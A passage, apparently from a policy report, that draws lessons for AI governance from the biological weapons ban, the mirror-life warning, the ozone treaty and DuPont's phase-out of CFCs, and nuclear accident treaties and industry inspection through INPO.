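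The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug organisation, to expand a secret weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and it used gene splicing. The molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded Soviet leaders that the new genetics could produce better weapons, so the possibility that made Berg hesitate gave them a reason to invest.

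Soviet officials also found it hard to believe that the Americans had stopped, according to people who worked in the Soviet programme. The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and left the United States with no convincing way to show that it was complying.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson investigated their account in the 1980s and found it plausible.

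In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

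Scientists abroad could measure fallout from nuclear tests without Soviet permission, but to investigate the leak at Sverdlovsk they needed access to the city and its people, which took 13 years to get. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, revealed far more about the programme than the leak had after he fled to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Moscow in private and obtained some visits to Soviet laboratories, but the visits ended in the 1990s in disputes over access to military sites.

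Negotiators began work on a verification protocol for the treaty in 1995. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories, allow visits to them and accept investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had also worried about their trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

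Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, nevertheless count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violators. That is fair if success means that few countries have such weapons. The ban is less persuasive as a model for two rivals, because one of its two most important parties broke it on a huge scale. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that states are reluctant to give up militarily valuable weapons, and that a ban on weapons that can be developed in secret may need formal verification.

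Both conditions are less favourable for AI than they were for biological weapons. Nixon's advisers thought those weapons were of little use to the United States, whereas the American and Chinese governments expect great advantages from AI. A demonstration that a model can break into hardened computer networks is evidence of danger, but it may also make a military want the model. AI companies, like the drug companies in 2001, also have secrets that inspectors might see.

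### Why biologists once wanted mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Chemists already make mirror proteins and mirror DNA, which can be useful in medicine because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. No laboratory has yet made a living mirror cell.

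In 1992, chemists at Purdue University warned that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but few biologists took the danger seriously while the technology seemed remote. Early enthusiasts thought mirror life would be safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, proposed it as a contained system that would not affect other life.

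In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and picked mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute and attended the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease had been in the room.

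That year Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman put the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them found a flaw. In late 2023 and early 2024 a larger group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Glass was also persuaded, and realised that his work over the past 20 years might help cause a catastrophe.

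In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church, Glass, Esvelt and three scientists at Chinese institutions, published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They write that most of them had begun as sceptics. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

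### The immune-evasion argument

Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. It first has to detect them, using receptors on immune cells that recognise the shape of certain molecules. In a mirror bacterium, nearly all of these shapes would be reversed, so the receptors would mostly fail to bind and the usual alarm signals might never start.

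Some immune cells might swallow the bacteria anyway, as they can swallow latex beads, but their digestive enzymes would struggle to cut up the mirror proteins. The body normally displays short pieces of a germ's proteins to other immune cells, which help to start antibody production. Antibodies can bind to almost any shape, including a mirror one, but without these pieces the body might never receive the signal to make enough of them. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up and did not reliably cause an antibody response.

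A mirror bacterium could not use most ordinary sugars, but it could use some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol and many fatty acids. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, say that *E. coli* can live on a suitable carbon source at just 20 micrograms per litre, and that blood and other tissues contain nutrients without handedness. Even a slow-growing mirror bacterium might kill its host if almost nothing removed it. Outside the body, viruses that infect bacteria could not copy themselves inside a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest it.

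Inherited immune disorders give some idea of the consequences. Cooper and Sweere describe one kind that disables the early alarm and another that disables the display of protein pieces. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. A mirror bacterium might get past both defences at once.

### How strong is the evidence?

The steps of the argument rest on experiments with mirror molecules, but predictions about a whole mirror organism are much less certain. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that the anthrax bacterium has a capsule made of right-handed amino acids. A vaccine based on this material produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. The immune system can therefore respond to some mirror molecules, although Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that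 such a response would be enough.

A patient's protection depends heavily on how the surviving defences work together. Suppose three independent defences each had a 30% chance of working. If any one of them could clear the infection alone, the patient would be protected 66% of the time. If all three had to work in sequence, the figure would be 3%. Cooper and Sweere say the real immune system is too complex for anyone to calculate where it would fall between these extremes.

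Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that he would rank mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China says that creating such organisms is far beyond present science. Zhu's doubts are mostly about timing and do not show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless. Imperiale and Casadevall applied a test they had developed years earlier for experiments with dangerous viruses, and also concluded that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. Their support is useful because they did not help write the warning.

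Unlike the gene-splicing pause, a ban on mirror life has no easy way to end. Scientists in the 1970s could test modified bacteria by feeding them to mice, but nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first making one. Weakened strains would not solve the problem either. Adamala and colleagues argue that, once such a strain existed, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed such experiments.

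### What the warning has achieved

Scientists briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments before publishing, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Responses have since grown stronger, though most are still advice.

| Date | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Participants in an anniversary conference at Asilomar | Signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk |
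| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | Explained why it would not fund research towards mirror organisms |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called for international action, such as a global forum to set red lines |
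| July 2026 | US government | Barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms |

The American decision has the most force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. An institution that fails to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy does not restrict purely computational research in most cases, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would need new legislation. The National University of Singapore co-hosted an international meeting on mirror life in September 2026. Its article in The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, confirms that there is still no binding global ban.

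Two organisations are bringing scientists and policy experts together to work out how to prevent the creation of mirror life. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the scientists helped to found, supports research and meetings on the risk. It also staffs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose members include Chinese scientists and foreign-policy experts as well as Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that paid for some of the earliest work on the danger, is among the fund's backers and so also helps to pay for the policy work. This may make doubters suspicious, and the best answer to them is probably that some of the scientists involved once wanted to build mirror cells themselves.

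*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), warns that some governments or laboratories may still try to create mirror life. They might reject the evidence, trust their own containment, or believe that they could control mirror life as a weapon. The report urges the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Nixon similarly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union cheated on the ban that followed, so the report also calls for monitoring and verification.

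### When there is money in it

Scientists easily gave up trying to make mirror bacteria because they could continue almost all their other research. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, and argue that chemists can make useful ones without a living mirror cell. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, already consists almost entirely of mirror-image (right-handed) amino acids.

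Researchers find it harder to agree on limits when the work could be valuable. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they might make medicines more efficiently than chemists can. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that a speaker at a symposium in Japan presented estimates of the economic benefits that mirror life itself could bring. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he can imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment.

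Frontier developers are already in the position of Glass's imaginary company. The systems that worry them are more capable versions of the ones they sell, so they cannot give up the dangerous systems without losing some of their business. The mirror life warning is more relevant to systems that no company yet sells, such as AI that improves itself without human direction. Developers could agree not to develop these while their current products kept earning money. They would have to agree soon, before investors and customers came to depend on such systems.

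## The ozone layer: how measurements moved governments and DuPont

The American chemical company DuPont was selling about $600 million worth of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year when it decided in March 1988 to stop making them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It had sales to lose, whereas nobody was selling mirror bacteria when biologists turned against them. CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, expanded plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. They had no military value, which made cooperation easier than it is over nuclear weapons or AI. But this is the best documented case of scientific evidence changing a leading company's position, and the record is detailed enough to test how much the evidence mattered.

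### How CFCs destroy ozone

Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks down CFCs. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In June 1974 Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine.

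A chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps. It takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). This leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can repeat the process. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a summary from Columbia University. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops.

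DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised in the mid-1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. DuPont and other producers paid for academic research, and DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Johnson Wax, a customer that made household products, moved faster and dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975. Other companies followed, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

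The evidence then seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone, but by 1983 it had cut its estimate to between 2% and 4%. In 1981 industry scientists gave the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) an analysis of measurements from the 1970s. Three groups, one at DuPont, had each found a slight increase in ozone, too small to distinguish from chance. The measurements available at that point therefore supported DuPont's doubts, even though those doubts also suited its interests.

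### Agreements before proof

On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on CFCs.

That May, British scientists published measurements showing that the ozone over Antarctica each spring had fallen sharply. Researchers had expected a slow worldwide decline, and nobody had predicted a hole. Some thought chlorine had caused it, while others thought the cause was a natural process. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that the hole broke the political stalemate even as the scientific dispute grew fiercer, because it frightened people in a way that a declining trend never had.

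UNEP ran the negotiations on a treaty that would set limits on CFCs. According to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the United States first proposed a 95% cut in December 1986, then lowered this to 50% the following April under pressure from some of its own senior officials. In the summer of 1987 Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, held informal consultations in Brussels and then personally filled in the figures for the cuts in UNEP's draft, which gave governments a definite proposal to bargain over. On 16 September they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC consumption in industrialised countries by the end of the century.

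On the same day, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole. As it entered, chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone plummeted, according to readings later published in the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988). This was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone, but it came too late for the negotiators. *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, by Hoffman and Wells, notes that they had also set aside preliminary signs that ozone was already falling around the world.

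Governments had therefore agreed to halve CFC use without knowing what caused the hole. They probably found the uncertainty easier to accept because the cuts were gradual and the treaty let them change the targets later.

### The Ozone Trends Panel

In October 1986 NASA and partners including UNEP set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether ozone was falling worldwide. More than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the satellite and ground measurements instead of just reviewing published papers. In March 1988 the panel announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes that include most of the United States and Europe, and by as much as 6.2% in winter. More than half the ozone over Antarctica had gone in spring, and the panel held man-made chlorine mainly responsible.

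The panel was more cautious about the cause of the northern losses, and thought CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of them. It also rejected a satellite result showing a worldwide loss of about 1% a year, because earlier researchers had misjudged how fast part of the instrument was wearing out. Sceptics had more reason to trust the panel because it rejected evidence that would have strengthened the case against CFCs. Its members included Rowland, who had helped to start the controversy, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist employed by DuPont.

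### DuPont changes its position twice

DuPont first changed its position in 1986. That summer McFarland and Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its CFC division, calculated that continued growth in production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. In September DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions, although it still saw no immediate danger at current levels.

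It held to that position for another 18 months. On 22 February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise to stop production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings in mid-March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Heckert wrote to the senators again on 24 March to say that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely, but he gave no date.

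The panel's findings seem to have determined when DuPont gave up CFCs, but the company was already partway to that decision. It changed its mind within 20 days. McFarland and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the report was public, and senior managers accepted in less than a week. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Its managers also expected the findings to bring stricter rules, and one vice-president argued that a competitor would quit first and get the credit.

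### Were substitutes ready?

DuPont had little to lose from a phase-out. Smith (1998) notes that CFCs made up only 2% of its sales. In the early 1980s they earned an after-tax profit of 3%. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. At five times the price, it could sell a fifth as much and earn the same revenue.

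Limits on CFCs could be profitable for producers even before substitutes arrived, because scarcity would raise CFC prices. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that the treaty and the resulting shortages would bring the five American producers about $7 billion in profits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

The evidence does not support the claim, made in many accounts, that DuPont already had profitable substitutes when the ozone hole appeared in 1985. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, repeats this claim and counts ready solutions among the conditions that help a crisis lead to an agreement. DuPont had identified promising chemicals by 1980, but it stopped spending on them because customers would not pay more while CFCs were cheap. In September 1986 it estimated that, even with the right incentives,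 it would take about five years to test substitutes for toxicity, build factories and redesign equipment.

In March 1988 the main substitutes were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont's best hope for refrigeration, a compound called 134a, had not passed its safety tests. Another candidate, a solvent for the electronics industry, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont had a few products to offer, including a less harmful refrigerant it already made in bulk, but they could not replace CFCs in most uses.

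Most of the invention of CFC substitutes seems to have followed the treaty. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compares these substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After governments signed the Montreal Protocol, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles about them by 500%. DuPont's research spending fits this pattern. Smith finds that the company's spending on substitute research, as a share of sales, reached its normal level for research only in 1988.

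So the prospect of selling substitutes did influence DuPont, but the gamble depended on governments banning the cheaper CFCs. It partly failed because electronics companies did not wait for a new solvent and switched to cleaning with water or to processes that needed no cleaning. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result.

### The fear of uneven rules

DuPont had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20% of the world market because of the US ban on CFC sprays, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays at home. By 1986 the EPA was saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors too, and Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's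 support for the protocol depended on assurances that the Europeans would gain no advantage from it.

The Europeans, in turn, suspected that DuPont wanted limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they would accept only limits that allowed some growth. When safety rules might help a company beat its rivals, those rivals have reason to treat its support for the rules as weak evidence of danger. American AI companies that call for regulation face a similar suspicion.

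Fear of uneven rules explains DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 better than the science does, since the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute and DuPont itself saw no immediate danger. That fear does not explain why DuPont promised in March 1988 to go beyond the treaty, which already existed by then. The promise had limits, and DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, which it said was at the US government's request.

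### A treaty that could tighten

The limits agreed in Montreal were too weak. DuPont itself concluded in 1988 that they would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century. But the negotiators had made the limits easy to strengthen, an approach that The Option Space calls "start-and-strengthen".

| Agreement | Limit on CFC consumption in industrialised countries, compared with 1986 |
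|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase from July 1989, a 20% cut from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Later revisions | A 75% cut from 1994 and complete phase-out from 1996 |

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the original rules. Governments were to seek consensus on any further cut, but if they failed, two-thirds of those voting could impose it on all members, provided they represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limit took effect six months after the official notice, without ratification. The 50% cut would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of consumption voted to stop it.

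Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and bans on importing products containing CFCs were to follow. From 1993, CFCs that a member exported to a non-member counted towards the member's own consumption limit. A non-member could avoid the import bans by meeting the same limits as members and reporting its data. These rules reduced what a country could gain by refusing to join, and they protected companies in member countries from competitors elsewhere. They worked much like the European rules on lead solder.

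Poorer countries needed a different inducement. They argued that industrialised countries, which used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, had caused the problem. The original treaty let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person annually. This was a large loophole, because a country with a billion people could have used up to 300,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of the 1.14 million tonnes of CFCs and related chemicals that UNEP estimated the world had used in 1986.

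To close the loophole, industrialised countries agreed in London in 1990 to pay into a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. They also promised access to the technology but refused to make companies license it, and this refusal protected DuPont's expected profits. As amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gave developing countries until 2010 to end their CFC use.

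Standing panels of experts supplied the evidence for each revision. The treaty requires members to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from specialists they convene. By late 1990 there were three panels, covering ozone science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of substitutes. The third also reports on alternatives every year, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panels*. Governments could therefore learn that a deeper cut had become both necessary and affordable, and vote on it soon afterwards. There is no comparable treaty for scientific assessments of AI to inform.

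UNEP first gathered governments and scientists before anyone had agreed on limits, then proposed figures when negotiators needed them, and later provided the treaty's secretariat, which collects each country's reports on its production and trade. It had no power to force countries to join, but every country eventually did. According to The Option Space, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by 98% since 1990.

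## Nuclear reactor accidents: new treaties and an inspection body run by the industry

Nuclear power companies and the governments that license them changed their practices mostly after accidents, whereas scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer through years of measurements. The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan frightened people far away, but only Chernobyl quickly led to new treaties. After Three Mile Island, American operators created their own inspection body, which some people now recommend as a model for AI companies.

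| Accident | Harm abroad | Agreement between governments | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Almost none | None | US operators founded an inspection body that December |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions within five months | Operators founded a world association in 1989 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Far less than from Chernobyl | A non-binding action plan | Japan shut nearly all its reactors for years, and Germany gave up nuclear power |

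### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Other governments studied the accident but did not seek a treaty. The accident had not harmed their countries, and the United States could correct its own training and regulation.

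A commission appointed by President Carter told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the government's. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had not been close-knit before. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, quotes a description of each company at the time as an "independent barony".

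### How the institute works

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 American reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

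INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. The companies funded INPO according to how many reactors they owned, and its 2010 budget of $99 million came to a little under $1 million per reactor.

Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the companies' chief executives and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

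Operators also paid less to insure highly graded plants. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants, and its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to arrange equally good oversight and would probably have lost its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors and can close them, backs up INPO, which warns it of serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded inadequately, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs. The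 episode made INPO's reputation, although its private pressure had not been enough before the NRC closed the plant.

### Why operators accepted inspection by competitors

Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the operators' position. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them and bring stricter rules. They also had a direct financial stake in each other's safety. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, in effect made the operators insure each other.

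Operators had little to gain from a competitor's caution because most sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices. A company that neglected safety might save money but would not win many customers from a careful one. In the worked example of two AI developers, a developer that races alone gets 5, so a developer with a careful rival does better by holding back only if racing alone creates a risk above 10%. If racing alone got it only 3.5, a risk above 2.5% would be enough.

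A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems together. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose failings at both companies. They abruptly settled out of court under pressure from other plant owners, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

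On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, and did not give a full account until late August. As with fallout from bomb tests, other countries could measure the contamination without Soviet permission.

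The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna with ties to the United Nations, held a special session on 24–26 September 1986. Governments adopted two treaties there. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) set up a system for requesting and offering emergency help. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires governments to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

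The duty to warn applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then pass on other information that would help them limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, the weather and radiation readings. The treaty covers civilian and military reactors, fuel and waste facilities, and nuclear power sources in space. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

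The treaty sets no penalty for staying silent, and the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether other countries are at risk. But other countries can detect the radioactivity themselves, as Sweden did, so a government gains little by staying silent. An incident channel for AI, of the kind American and Chinese officials have discussed, would often lack this check, because an accident inside a company's computers may leave no trace abroad.

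The IAEA could produce the treaties quickly because it already had nuclear experts, lawyers and member governments from both sides of the Cold War. Its voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985 on emergency help and accident reporting gave the drafters a starting point. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA but not to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly Western countries that also worked on nuclear safety.

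The treaties also required little of governments, which did not have to close a reactor or admit an inspector. The notification treaty took effect on 27 October, thirty days after the first three countries agreed to be bound. The 1996 nuclear test ban, by contrast, is still not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

In 1989 the operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators on INPO's model. Its members review each other's plants and share data and lessons from accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, says that the association helps to review nearly every reactor in the world. Operators on both sides of the Cold War had accepted visits from foreign colleagues, although the 1986 treaties did not require them to.

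### Why Fukushima led to less

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA had more experience than in 1986, but its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

One reason is that governments had already agreed a duty to warn other countries of an accident, after Chernobyl showed that international law lacked one. Japan also told its neighbours about the accident, and the wind carried most of the radioactivity over the Pacific. The obvious next step was compulsory safety standards or inspections, which would have been a much heavier burden on governments than a duty to warn. Switzerland proposed a binding rule on reactor design, including improvements to old reactors where reasonable. In February 2015 governments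 settled for a declaration with no legal force.

In response to the Fukushima accident, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, and Germany decided to close its own for good. Neither government needed a rival's agreement to do this. Evidence of danger can therefore persuade governments to give up a technology at home without persuading them to accept international limits on it.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. It recommends drafting AI treaties in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after an accident. Chernobyl supports this advice, but Fukushima suggests that preparation is not enough if the remedy is too demanding. A duty to report AI accidents would probably be easier to adopt in a crisis than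 a limit on capabilities.

### Did the inspections make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable. A year after Three Mile Island they ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The National Commission also reports that emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s.

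INPO's contribution is hard to measure. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that the NRC also increased its inspections after Three Mile Island and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe. However, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

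Commercial incentives may have helped too. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Owners therefore often have a financial reason to run reactors safely, even in a competitive market.

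By 2002, corrosion had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, even though INPO, the industry's inspection body, had existed for more than two decades. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and their hurry to restart. If the last thin layer had burst, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island. The United States has not had another meltdown at a power plant since 1979, but Davis-Besse shows that this was partly luck.

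Outsiders also cannot check INPO's grades, because it keeps them secret. In 1985 the industry accepted every recommendation of a review by its leaders except one, which was to name the best plants and those that needed special attention. INPO also won a nine-year legal battle over its reports in 1993. It argues that plant staff speak more freely in private, which is plausible, and the NRC can read its assessments. But the public has to trust an organisation the industry funds, and independent researchers can hardly test whether its grades predict accidents. Rees obtained internal documents only because one operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was federally owned and had to release records.

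### What differs for AI companies

Frontier developers also depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one could turn the public against all of them. Trout gives another reason for them to check each other's work. Even well-meaning developers can misjudge a system, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will release something dangerous. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 23%. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, finds that those who write about domestic safety regulation are quite optimistic that AI can build on proven methods.

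Competition is much fiercer in AI, however. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and Trout thinks the race for market share leads them to neglect rare disasters. A nuclear operator that shuts a reactor for repairs loses some revenue, but a developer that delays a model may lose its customers and investors.

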